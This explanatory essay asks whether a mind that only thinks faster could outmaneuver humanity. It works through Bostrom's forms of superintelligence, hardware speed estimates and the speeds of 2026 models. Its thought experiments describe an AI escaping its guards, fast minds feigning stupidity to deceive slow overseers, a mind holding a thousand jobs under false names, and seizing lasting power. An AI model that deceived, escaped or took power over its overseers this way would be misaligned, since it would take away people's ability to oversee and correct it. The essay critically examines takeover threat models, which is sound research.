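# Could a mind outmaneuver humanity by thinking faster alone?

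## What does it mean for one mind to think faster than another?

A speed superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term. Such a mind need not be wiser or more inventive than a person. It would have the same thoughts and make the same mistakes as a person, but it might do a year of human thinking in about an hour.

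Writers disagree about whether thinking faster would be enough for a mind to outmaneuver humanity. The question comes up because electronic components switch millions of times faster than nerve cells fire, so extra speed looks like one of the easier ways for a machine to surpass people. Some writers conclude that humans would seem almost frozen to a fast mind and could do little to stop it. Others answer that it would still have to wait for experiments, machines and people, that extra thinking has diminishing returns, and that billions of humans think in parallel and already control the world's resources. The two sides often mean different things by "fast", so the terms need to be defined first.

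### Speed and throughput

The *speedup factor*, s, is the number of hours of thinking a fast mind does in one hour by the clock, where a human does one. *Calendar time* is time by an ordinary clock, the time in which humans, cells and machines run. *Subjective time* is time counted in the thinking of the fast mind. Converting one to the other takes a single multiplication:

subjective time = s × calendar time

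At s = 1,000, an hour-long meeting lasts a thousand subjective hours, or about six weeks.

Only thinking speeds up. The world's *response time*, the calendar time between an action and its result, such as a test result, a delivery or a reply, does not change, so it feels longer to the faster mind. If a colleague takes an hour to answer an email, a mind at s = 10,000 waits nearly fourteen subjective months.

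Serial speed is also easy to confuse with throughput. *Serial speed* is how fast one chain of thought runs when each step depends on the last. *Throughput* is the total thinking done per hour by all minds or copies together. A single mind at s = 1,000 and a thousand ordinary people have the same throughput, a thousand hours of thinking per hour. But if a proof would take an ordinary person a thousand hours, and each step needs the result of the step before, the fast mind finishes in an hour. The thousand people still need a thousand hours, because only one of them can work at a time. Most real jobs fall between this case and one that splits into a thousand independent parts.

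### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom sorts superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the first as a system with the abilities of a typical human mind but far greater speed. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, defines the second as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Even the largest of today's companies, governments and scientific communities do not qualify, because they are among the existing systems that a collective superintelligence must far exceed. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes the third as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual analogy is the gap between humans and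 other animals, such as dogs, which could not understand a contract however much time they had.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the forms of superintelligence to a baker who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The guide also covers Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. The forms differ in direct reach because each is especially good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could in time build the others. This makes it harder to judge speed alone, since a fast mind that spends subjective centuries building a cleverer successor is no longer relying only on speed, even if speed made the successor possible.

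Arguments about AI rarely separate speed from throughput and quality. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, describes machine geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep or eat, copy themselves and trade experiences. Only the first of those advantages is speed. Copying raises throughput, and the supplement adds that the quality of the AI's thinking would improve as well. In a short piece for Edge in 2009, Bostrom put the speed of an artificial neuron at a million times that of a biological one, and added that better architecture and learning algorithms might matter even more. If that is right, an argument that starts from speed but also assumes better thinking may owe most of its force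 to the second assumption.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a mind that gets faster but does not otherwise change does not count as more intelligent. The same rule applies to the question of what speed alone could do.

### What "alone" and "outmaneuver" mean

"Alone" means one mind, with no copies of itself. It thinks about as well as a very capable human professional and starts with the knowledge such a person has, but no head start in money, machines, weapons or followers. It may study, earn money and recruit people afterwards, and whatever it gains that way counts as a product of its speed. The clearest hypothetical case is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular human brain close enough to behave as that person would, running on fast hardware. Changing the hardware's speed changes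 s without changing the person.

We also assume that the fast mind stays sane and motivated. This is generous, because a real person shut away to think for a thousand years would very likely lose track of what they were doing or go insane.

"Outmaneuver" is looser, and people use it for at least three achievements of very different size. The smallest is winning a single contest, such as a game of chess against the clock, an auction or a negotiation. The second is escaping a constraint, such as a guard, a contractual limit or a software barrier meant to contain the mind. The largest is gaining power over humanity that people cannot later reverse. A mind could win every chess game it played without coming close to that kind of power. Escaping a constraint also falls well short of it, because the mind would still face everyone trying to recapture it.

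Yudkowsky and Soares have the third sense in mind. They argue that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a "decisive advantage", and their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The example gives some support to the idea that a modest advantage can grow into a large one, but it doesn't show that faster thinking is such an advantage, because the edge they credit to conquering groups lay in science, technology and strategic planning.

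### What a speedup buys in time

The table converts calendar time into subjective time for four values of s.

| Speedup factor s | One second lasts | One day lasts | One year lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 days | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 2,700 years | 1,000,000 years |

Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom illustrates the two larger speedup factors. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic holds up. At the lower speed, three seconds equal a little over eight hours, enough to read most books, and a four-hour afternoon equals 40,000 hours,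 or about twenty years of full-time work, more than enough for a thesis. At the higher speed, an eight-hour day equals about 900 years of uninterrupted work.

The rows describe such different situations that conclusions about one should not be applied to another. A mind at s = 10 has ten days of thinking time for each calendar day. It can still hold a conversation with a human, though the slow pace would be tedious. At s = 10,000, it can fit a full human career's worth of thinking between one morning and the next. At a million, it could think for more than a week during each second of a phone call.

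### Where the large figures come from

Estimates of how much faster a machine mind could think come from comparing components, since nobody has measured a human-like mind running at ten thousand times human speed. Transistors switch on and off billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, by Yudkowsky and Soares's count. A billion divided by a hundred is ten million, and *Superintelligence 5* gives the same ratio in its summary of Bostrom's list of hardware advantages.

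That ratio does not measure speed of thought, because a transistor does far less in one switch than a neuron does in one firing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore allow a thousand sequential transistor steps for each neural spike, as though a pulse met 999 other influences on its way and each altered the next. This reduces the ratio from ten million to 10,000. They allow this many steps because a naive model, in which every neuron is either firing or silent and fixed circuitry works out the next state, would run at transistor speed but probably would not do what a brain does. Real spikes rise and fall at different rates, and a brain with hard-wired rules cannot learn.

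They call this allowance very generous, but it covers only carrying the information in a spike. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that needed a chain of well over a thousand steps. They offer the allowance as a lower bound on one aspect of what is physically possible, not as a forecast of how many operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would take.

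The millionfold figure can come from the same allowance of a thousand steps. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes a brain-like design in fast circuitry that computes a thought in about a thousand clock cycles. At billions of cycles a second, it lives through a subjective year every thirty seconds. A billion cycles divided by a thousand gives a million thoughts a second, which is a millionfold speedup only if a person has roughly one thought a second. Yudkowsky and Soares instead allow a thousand steps for each spike of a neuron that fires a hundred times a second. The hundredfold gap between 10,000 and 1,000,000 comes from that choice of unit, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth.

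### Clock speed is not speed of thought

Ege Erdil, a researcher who writes on AI progress, argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that a chip's clock speed doesn't measure how fast an AI thinks. The clock in a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, but Erdil points out that nothing useful finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching a number from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, the smallest of which takes about 4.5 microseconds. One that makes good use of the chip takes around 100 microseconds.

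These delays add up over the roughly 100 layers of a typical large model, each of which needs at least two multiplications that must be done in sequence. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds and produce one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model outputs at each step. That is about 50 tokens a second, or about 28 million clock ticks per token. The chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, so its total throughput is far higher, but it must finish each token in a response before starting the next. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than humans.

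Erdil would rather compare AIs with humans by total arithmetic, and would consider it fair to call AI cognition faster "in some important sense" if all AIs together did orders of magnitude more operations per second than all human brains. This total is worth tracking, but in the terms used above it is throughput, and a large lead in it would make the AIs a collective superintelligence rather than a fast mind.

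The objection shows that we can't conclude an AI thinks millions of times faster than a person just because its chip ticks a billion times a second. It does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose figure of 10,000 describes a machine that nobody has built. In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models argued that such a machine is possible, because a model could run about a million times faster than a brain if every connection in its network had its own multiplier. A model the size of GPT-3 would need roughly 310,000 times as many multipliers as there are on one H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. Someone replied that the idea was "quite speculative". The engineer also thought that nobody would build it soon, since slower systems that share hardware among many users earn more from the same silicon.

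### How fast models run in 2026

By a rough conversion from the same discussion, fifty tokens a second is about 20 words a second, while a person typing quickly manages about one. Most people read about four words a second. The table uses that conversion for output speeds from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in autumn 2026 and for one figure OpenAI published in August.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of a fast typist | Multiple of an ordinary reader |
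|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 27 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 36 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 38 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 300 | 75 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 470 | 120 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 630 | 160 |

A more common conversion of three-quarters of a word per token would nearly double the multiples. Speed and quality also trade off, so a fast model is not necessarily a good one. Artificial Analysis scores Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 on its intelligence index and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the third-fastest model on the list at 428 tokens a second, at 14.

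Ultrafast mode is the most informative row for this reason. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes it as the same GPT-5.6 Sol running up to 14 times faster than standard on Cerebras chips. Cerebras's own account, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), reports no loss of quality. That is close to a pure change in s. In October the newer GPT-6 Astra got a similar mode on Nvidia hardware, which generates tokens up to eight times faster than its standard mode, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. So Erdil's 50 tokens a second reflected the chips and prices of its day. A speedup of 10,000 would take 25,000 tokens a second measured against the typist, about 33 times the Ultrafast rate, or 100,000 measured against the reader, about 130 times that rate.

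The time taken to finish a task may still be a better basis for s than tokens per second. By the same leaderboard's measurements, Claude Opus 5.5 on its heaviest setting spends more than ten minutes on a question before it starts to answer, enough time for nearly 60,000 tokens at 94 tokens a second. If a person could settle the question with a few hundred words of thought, the model's per-token lead would disappear over the whole problem, but if the person would have needed a week, the model's speedup is far larger than any in the table. Measured this way, s varies from task to task.

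## Why do some hold that speed alone would be enough?

The best-known arguments for the power of speed use speedup factors from ten thousand to about sixty billion, but they don't depend on the exact figure. Most are stories in which one side has years to think while the other has minutes. In several, the fast side also has greater numbers, more talent or careless opponents, and those advantages have to be removed before the story counts as evidence about speed alone.

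### A prisoner with slow guards

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave one of the earliest thought experiments supporting this view. He was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who agreed that superhuman machines were coming but argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own home, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would find a way to escape.

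At s = 1,000,000, five years of planning last a little over two and a half minutes for the masters. While a guard spends five seconds reading a note, the prisoner has another two months to think. Ordinary supervision, in which someone follows what the prisoner is doing and steps in when it looks suspicious, becomes impossible.

Vinge called this fast-thinking superintelligence "weak superhumanity". His "strong superhumanity" meant more than a faster human-equivalent mind, and is close to what Bostrom later called quality superintelligence. The locked house thought experiment tests speed alone, because the prisoner is the reader, with no copies and no extra talent.

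The prisoner in Vinge's example only has to escape, which is a modest goal. The example gives no reason to think the same few years of planning would be enough to overpower a society.

The prisoner also gets very little new information during those years. If one exchange with a guard takes ten seconds, the prisoner can have only about sixteen in five subjective years. A plan that depends on getting to know a particular guard, or earning the guard's trust, might need a day of the guard's time, which is 2,700 years of the prisoner's. So "a period of years" is enough only if the prisoner can work out the escape from what he or she already knows. The size of s matters too. At s = 10,000, the same five years take more than four hours of the guards' time, and at s = 10 they take six months.

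Vinge himself did not base his forecast on speed. He guessed that a weakly superhuman mind, one that is only faster than a human's, would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and he doubted that a dog's mind run very fast would ever reach a human insight. He complained that too many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he thought the strong kind was the better guide to the future.

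### A world that seems frozen

In Bostrom's best-known illustration of a fast mind, which Milan reproduces, your mind runs at 10,000 times human speed and a friend drops a teacup. You watch the cup sink toward the carpet "over the course of several hours", like a comet drifting toward a distant planet, while your friend's brain slowly registers the accident and their face gradually shows dismay. In the meantime you can order a replacement cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

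The estimate of hours is a little high. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is 75 subjective minutes at s = 10,000. The fall would last three subjective hours only if your friend dropped the cup from nearly six metres. But 75 minutes is still a long time to think about a falling cup, and your friend would take most of an hour to begin reacting.

You can't catch the cup in those 75 minutes unless something near it can already move fast enough. If you order the replacement with next-day delivery, it arrives about 27 subjective years later. Bostrom's scene therefore gives the fast mind an enormous lead in noticing and planning but none in moving things. Supporters of the argument usually emphasize the lead in planning.

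*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* compares watching a person walk to work, for a mind sped up a million times, to watching grass grow. A brisk walker would cover about twelve centimetres per subjective day, which is faster than a lawn grows but still very slow.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch used this impression to argue that AI could be dangerous. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, he writes that he had spent about twelve years arguing that AI could destroy humanity. Listeners kept asking for a specific story of how it would happen, and when he gave them one, they thought of a way to prevent that particular story and stopped worrying. So he began showing them a slow-motion film of people as a train comes to a stop, then asking them to imagine a year in which advanced AI all over the world makes decisions and acts 10 million times faster than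 people do. For the AI, that year lasts 10 million years, and the humans in it are "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" objects. Critch argues that human civilization shows little regard for plants and insects, and that a digital civilization might show as little for humans.

He had tried the comparison on about thirty people. Roughly half saw the film, and they seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas of how things could go wrong. This is evidence that the film holds people's attention, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion is true. Critch added in the discussion that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient.

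One reader calculated from the frame rates that the film slows the world by a factor of about 26. At the speedup Critch describes, the world would look nearly 400,000 times slower still. People already look almost like statues at a factor of 26, but that is weak evidence that a faster mind could outmaneuver them. GPT-6 Astra already outpaces a quick typist by about that factor, and people who deal with it are not helpless.

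Critch's scenario also involves more than speed. It has many AI systems, which run all over the world and form a civilization, and he assumes that they act faster as well as decide faster. Another reader objected to the faster actions, because motors and limbs become hard to control above certain speeds. A third pointed out that the energy needed to move something rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that flies 100 times faster needs at least 10,000 times the energy. Without the extra systems and fast limbs, the AI would be in the same position as Bostrom's observer, who can see the cup falling but can't reach it.

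### A civilization against slow aliens

The most detailed story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), makes humanity the fast side. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes form a binary signal aimed at Earth, and almost all of the planet's brainpower goes into decoding it. The signal stops after a month and a half and about 4.2 million bits. A second batch arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that.

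Each batch is one frame of a video. Physicists work out that the frames show objects moving in a space with more dimensions than ours, and after the first few frames they have a good theory of its physics. Thousands of years later, the frames show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humans the word for "rock". Humanity concludes that its universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer, and that the aliens are not very bright and badly underestimate humans. People act stupid, learn alien psychology, talk the aliens into giving them access to a network, and use alien laboratories and one alien helper to build machines that can work at a reasonable speed. The aliens never suspect anything. The reader is meant to see that humans today would be in the aliens' position if they built a fast AI.

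The events of the story take three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. That is a speedup factor of about 61 billion, six million times the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares later derived from transistors and neurons. The table uses the 61 billion factor to convert the durations of the story's main stages between the two timescales.

| Stage of the story | Time for the humans | Time for the aliens |
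|---|---|---|
| Wait between two frames | 10 years | 5 thousandths of a second |
| Wait until the aliens explain how to reply | 1 million years | 9 minutes |
| Learning alien psychology and winning network access | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| Working out how the network operates | 580,000 years | 5 minutes |
| The whole plan | 500 million years | 3 days |

The stages that depend on thinking and talking take less than an hour of alien time in total. Yudkowsky doesn't say what takes up the rest of the three days, but it is presumably alien laboratory work, deliveries and the helper's own work, which no amount of human thinking could speed up. Even though the humans think sixty billion times faster than the aliens, how long the plan takes depends mostly on how fast things happen in the aliens' world.

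Speed is only one of the humans' advantages. They are also a whole civilization, far more talented than we are, and the aliens they face are less intelligent as well as slower. The humans estimate that an alien Einstein might be about as able as one of their own undergraduates. In the last lines, Yudkowsky writes that the aliens failed to realise that humans "were smarter than them, and thought faster". The moral he draws is about how much a good reasoner could infer from very little data, rather than about speed.

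No one person in the story has to think for half a billion years, either. Most of humanity waits in frozen storage while a crew of nine geniuses, cloned from people known to work well together, runs the planet. Over that time, a hundred million people join the crew, grow old and go into storage. A lone fast mind would have no fresh colleagues to take over when it got tired or stuck.

With a more usual speedup, a fast mind has much less time than in Yudkowsky's story. In three days, a single mind has 82 subjective years at s = 10,000 and 8,200 at a million. Eighty-two years is plenty of time to prepare for a negotiation, but it is only one long lifetime, and Yudkowsky's humans needed a million years before they could even answer.

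Yudkowsky and Soares tell a shorter story of the same kind elsewhere in their online supplement. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* imagines a civilization full of copies of Steve Jobs, Marie Curie and John von Neumann, along with some of the world's best workers and programmers, all running at 10,000 times our speed. It would notice that waiting for experiments was its main bottleneck and work to shorten the wait, partly by building faster tools. This is plausible, but the civilization has many minds and exceptional talent as well as speed.

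*How smart could a superintelligence get?* comes closer to an argument for speed alone when it claims that superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough, because even small advantages "can compound extremely quickly". Whether speed compounds depends on what the mind is accumulating. Skill and understanding can build up in subjective time, as fast as the mind can learn, but money, territory and allies build up in calendar time. An investment that returns five per cent a year returns the same to a fast mind as to anyone else, and at s = 10,000 that mind waits ten thousand subjective years for each year's return.

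### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step, but with the extras removed it needs at least four premises:

1. A fast mind does far more thinking per calendar day than its opponents.
2. Thinking time can stand in for talent, staff and rehearsal.
3. Opponents cannot respond within the fast mind's planning time.
4. The world offers enough observations and actions for the fast mind to use its plans.

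If all four hold, a mind whose only advantage is speed could outplan its opponents and carry out its plans before they could stop it.

The first premise holds for serial speed but fails for throughput, the total amount of thinking done. At s = 10,000, one mind gets 240,000 hours of thinking out of each day, as much as 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. No single opponent or committee comes near that. But humanity's eight billion people, awake for sixteen hours a day, have about 128 billion hours between them, half a million times as many. Supporters can fairly answer that hardly any of those people are thinking about the fast mind, and that their hours don't form a single chain of thought. It therefore matters whether many people thinking in parallel can match one fast mind.

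### Can time replace talent and staff?

Much everyday experience supports the second premise. A good student with a week can often solve a problem that a brilliant one solves in an hour. Extra time also makes up for nerves and carelessness. A reader of Critch's post listed, among the obvious gains for a very fast human-level mind, that it would never make a stupid mistake from distraction or haste. At s = 10,000, a one-second pause before answering a question would give such a mind nearly three hours to consider its reply from several angles and look things up, and the other person would think it had answered at once.

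The same reader thought that a fast mind could talk to thousands of people at once and give each of them its full attention. If someone was unimpressed, it could hang up and try someone else. Another reader added that it could hold a thousand jobs under a thousand names. The mind could do this without copying itself. At s = 1,000, each clock second contains a thousand subjective seconds, one for each of a thousand conversations. The work would be tiring, because after every second of one conversation the mind would spend more than sixteen subjective minutes on the others before returning to it, and an ordinary person would need very good notes to keep track. Still, the example shows how speed can do much of what greater numbers would, and it may be the best reason to take a fast but otherwise ordinary mind seriously.

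*Superintelligence 5* makes the point more generally. A group is slower at any step that can't be divided, and it also has to spend effort on communication. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet find it only a bit sooner than one person would, while someone who runs at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time. The guide suggests that a fast intelligence can therefore do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. Members of a group may know different things and approach problems differently, but the guide answers that a fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. That seems right up to a point. A person can try to think like an engineer and then like a diplomat, but will not know what real ones know without years of study and practice, and some of that practice takes calendar time however fast the person thinks. The claim also covers only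 groups whose total capacity is similar to the fast mind's, and humanity is a much larger group than that.

A third argument for speed is that it allows more mental rehearsal. Vinge observed that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try out possibilities in their heads instead of living through them. He expected machines that could run such simulations much faster still to bring an equally radical change. The comparison is suggestive, but the step from natural selection to thought changed the method as well as the speed.

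*If Anyone Builds It* makes a more down-to-earth case. Software is easy to change, so programmers experiment constantly and fix whatever breaks. A space probe is expensive to test, so engineers spend a long time getting the design right before launch. People already think more when tests are harder to run, and a fast mind would have to wait subjective years for the result of every test. On this view, it would behave like the probe's engineers and get most things right the first time.

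The probe's engineers, however, can rely on centuries of tested physics. Testing a political campaign or a new drug in one's head is less reliable, because the result depends on how well one understands the voters or the cells. The second premise is therefore open to the objections that extra thinking helps less and less and that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from the same evidence. A supporter may reply that the fast mind would spend its time making itself smarter, but it would then have an advantage besides speed.

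### Planning before anyone can respond

In the discussion of Critch's film, someone suggested imagining a war, or a rivalry between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year. A human would be in roughly that position against a mind at s = 100. Perfect secrecy would do little to make up for the lost 361 days, and most people would bet on the side with the full year.

Institutions are slower than the people in them. Their *decision cycle*, the calendar time they need to notice something, decide and act, can be weeks or months. If a board meets once a month, a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human (s = 10,000) has more than 800 subjective years between meetings.

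A simple inequality shows how far this helps. Suppose that a plan needs H hours of thinking and A hours of action by the clock, and that its opponents have a decision cycle of D hours, starting when the planning starts. The plan takes them by surprise if

H / s + A < D

Suppose a plan needs five years of thought at human speed and two days of action, and a government needs a week to respond. A mind thinking 10 times as fast as a human would take more than six months to complete the plan, leaving the government ample time. At 1,000 times human speed, it would take just under four days, and the government would be too late. At a million times, it would take a little over two days, which wouldn't change the outcome. If the action took six months instead of two days, the government would have time to respond however fast the mind thought.

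The comparison to a war with a four-day year leaves out A. In that war, the side with the full year can march, build and recruit on all 365 days. But a mind at s = 100 would think for 365 days while its soldiers and factories had fewer than four days to act.

D can also be close to zero when the opponents have done their thinking in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company as a whole might take months to think about shoplifting, but an employee can step in as quickly as anyone else because the company worked out its procedures and hired its staff long before. A locked door can stop a thief without anyone having to think at that moment. The third premise is therefore weak unless the fast mind does something that nobody prepared for. The objection that a slow opponent in a stronger position could hold out is aimed at this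 premise.

### Does the world give a fast mind enough to work with?

The stories mostly assume the fourth premise. Bostrom's observer has a shop that takes orders, and Yudkowsky's humans get a network, laboratories and someone willing to do physical work for them. Vinge's prisoner has the least to work with, only limited data access, and achieves the least.

Supporters don't think these resources would be hard to get. The readers who imagined a fast mind with a thousand jobs pointed out that it would soon have money to hire people. It could send an employee wherever it needed someone, and companies can supply the credibility and bodies it lacks. This is a sensible answer to the worry that a mind without a body can't do anything. But employees still work at human speed, so hiring increases how much the mind can get done but barely changes A for any job whose steps must happen in order.

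Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a civilization of minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for results. But they expect the delay to be much smaller than people assume. Its length depends on how many experiments the minds can skip and how much of what they work with, such as software, can respond at close to their speed.

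Another of Critch's readers asked for at least one concrete thing that a fast mind could do and people could not, because of speed alone. The thousand simultaneous conversations are a fair candidate. The reader who suggested them thought they might be enough to organise a revolution. The reader who had asked for an example agreed that they would be a very large advantage but thought a world-ending revolt still depended on too many humans. People would have to be persuaded, meet, argue, change their minds and turn up, all at their usual speed.

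Lasting power over humanity therefore depends on much stronger versions of the last two premises than an auction or an escape does. They would have to hold for months or years, across everything people own and guard, while the fast mind's opponents had time to notice and start planning too.

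## How much can a mind learn by thinking longer about the same evidence?

A mind that speeds up has more time to think about each observation, but it doesn't get more observations. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined an agent that acts on an environment and receives observations from it, and worked out what happens when the speed of one or both changes.

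If an agent and its environment speed up equally, their interactions stay the same. If everything in a simulated city ran a thousand times faster, its people would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information per action. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who start answering faster. The agent's decisions are better informed but less reasoned, because it has less time to consider each piece of information, and past some point it can't use additional information. If only the agent speeds up, it can think about each observation for longer, but new observations rarely arrive by its own clock.

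The table puts numbers on this for an agent that starts with one report an hour, using a speedup of 1,000.

| What speeds up | Reports per calendar hour | Hours of thought per calendar hour | Time to think about each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 hour |
| Agent and environment | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| Environment only | 1,000 | 1 | 3.6 seconds |
| Agent only | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 hours (about six weeks) |

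The fast agent in the last row is short of information only relative to how fast it thinks. It gets the same hourly report as a person in its position but has what feels to it like six weeks to think about each one, so its decisions should be better than that person's. Hutter expects this too, but suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

### A ceiling that speed does not raise

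A short inequality expresses the limit. Let D be all the evidence a mind has, including everything it already knew. V(D, t) is the expected value of the decision the mind reaches after t hours of thought. Vmax(D) is the expected value of the decision an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence, with unlimited time and no mistakes. Then

V(D, t) ≤ Vmax(D)

A fast mind gets t = s × T hours of thought in T clock hours. A larger s can bring the left side of the inequality closer to the right, but only new evidence can change the right side, which doesn't depend on s. The inequality holds on average, so a poor reasoner can still get lucky in a particular case.

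The usual model of an ideal reasoner considers every explanation that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights by the rules of probability after each observation. Hutter's version, AIXI, also plans its actions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, says this theory shows the maximum data efficiency that any intelligent system could reach. The report also lists incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement among the limits that even a superintelligence would face.

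How much a mind can improve by thinking longer before it reaches the limit depends on the problem. Hutter's simplest example is tic-tac-toe, which has a perfect strategy that most adults can learn. Against someone who plays it, a mind at s = 1,000,000 can do no better than draw. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line to the end is far beyond any existing computer, so more thought still leads to better moves.

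The players in both games can see the whole board, but Vinge's prisoner can see only part of the situation. From a few notes, the prisoner might work out a good deal about how the guards think, but not whether the back gate is locked if nothing in the notes depends on it. With another thousand years to think, the prisoner could plan for both a locked and an unlocked gate but still wouldn't know which plan to use.

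More thought doesn't always bring a mind closer to the ceiling, either. Hutter points out that many AI algorithms improve with extra computing and, on some simple planning problems, eventually reach the best possible answer. On realistic learning problems, though, they tend to level off below it.

### Ten answers for a thousand explanations

Suppose exactly one of a machine's 1,000 parts has failed, and each part is equally likely to be the faulty one. A test can show whether the faulty part is in any group you choose. The best first test covers 500 parts, because either answer rules out half of the 1,000. The second test leaves 250 parts, the third leaves 125, and the next seven leave at most 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so finding the faulty part takes up to ten tests. In general, telling N equally likely explanations apart takes about log₂ N yes-or-no answers, and log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97.

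Five yes-or-no answers can form only 32 different sequences, so even a perfect strategy can name the right part in at most 32 of the 1,000 cases. More thinking can't raise the chance of success above 3.2 per cent, whether s is 1 or 1,000,000.

Thinking does help in choosing the tests. Someone who checks the parts one at a time needs about 500 tests on average, so if each test takes a day, working out the halving method saves well over a year. But a fast mind can make that saving only once, and it gains no advantage over a human mechanic who already knows the method. A mind that ruled out only a quarter of the remaining parts with each test would need about 24 tests, so even quite inefficient reasoning sometimes adds only a few weeks.

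Real tests also make mistakes. Yudkowsky's essay *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* imagines a lottery with about 131 million combinations and a box that always beeps for the winning one but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. Each beep provides two bits of evidence, which quadruples the odds that a combination is the winner. A losing combination has only about a one in a million chance of getting beeps from ten such boxes, but with 131 million combinations, more than a hundred losers would pass. Even a combination that passes fourteen boxes has only about a two in three chance of being the winner. A fast mind could find a combination that passes ten boxes much sooner than a person could, but that combination would be just as likely to be a loser.

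### Thinking about what to ask

A fast mind can use its extra time to choose which observation to make next. This is the one way that thinking can raise the ceiling, because a better question adds more to D. Statisticians measure the quality of a question by its expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if you knew the truth

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Twenty Questions in which the player already knows that the mystery person is a man born in the twentieth century. Asking "Was this person born in Antarctica?" gains almost no information, because the answer is nearly certain to be no. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only about 0.01 bits, because the answer would be about as hard to predict even if the player knew who he was. Asking "Is this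 person European?" gains 0.80 bits, because the question splits the candidates fairly evenly and has a clear answer.

The method has a language model list people who fit the answers so far, draft several questions, estimate how much it would learn from each and ask the best one. On average, this raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over just prompting the model for a question. The model improved because the answers it got were more informative, without getting more of them. However well the questions are chosen, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most about a million candidates.

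Extra thought doesn't automatically produce better questions. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) had a small open model play the same game about animals, plants, celebrities and countries. When the model reasoned before each question, it solved fewer games in all four categories than when it didn't. After they trained its reasoning to pick informative questions, it beat both of its earlier results in every category.

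A version trained on guessing diseases then questioned simulated patients, asking each five questions. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent in dermatology and from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent in other specialties. Those gains amount to only four and five more correct diagnoses, so the medical result is weak evidence. The game result is firmer, but a human professional is presumably better than a small untrained model at noticing when a question is useless.

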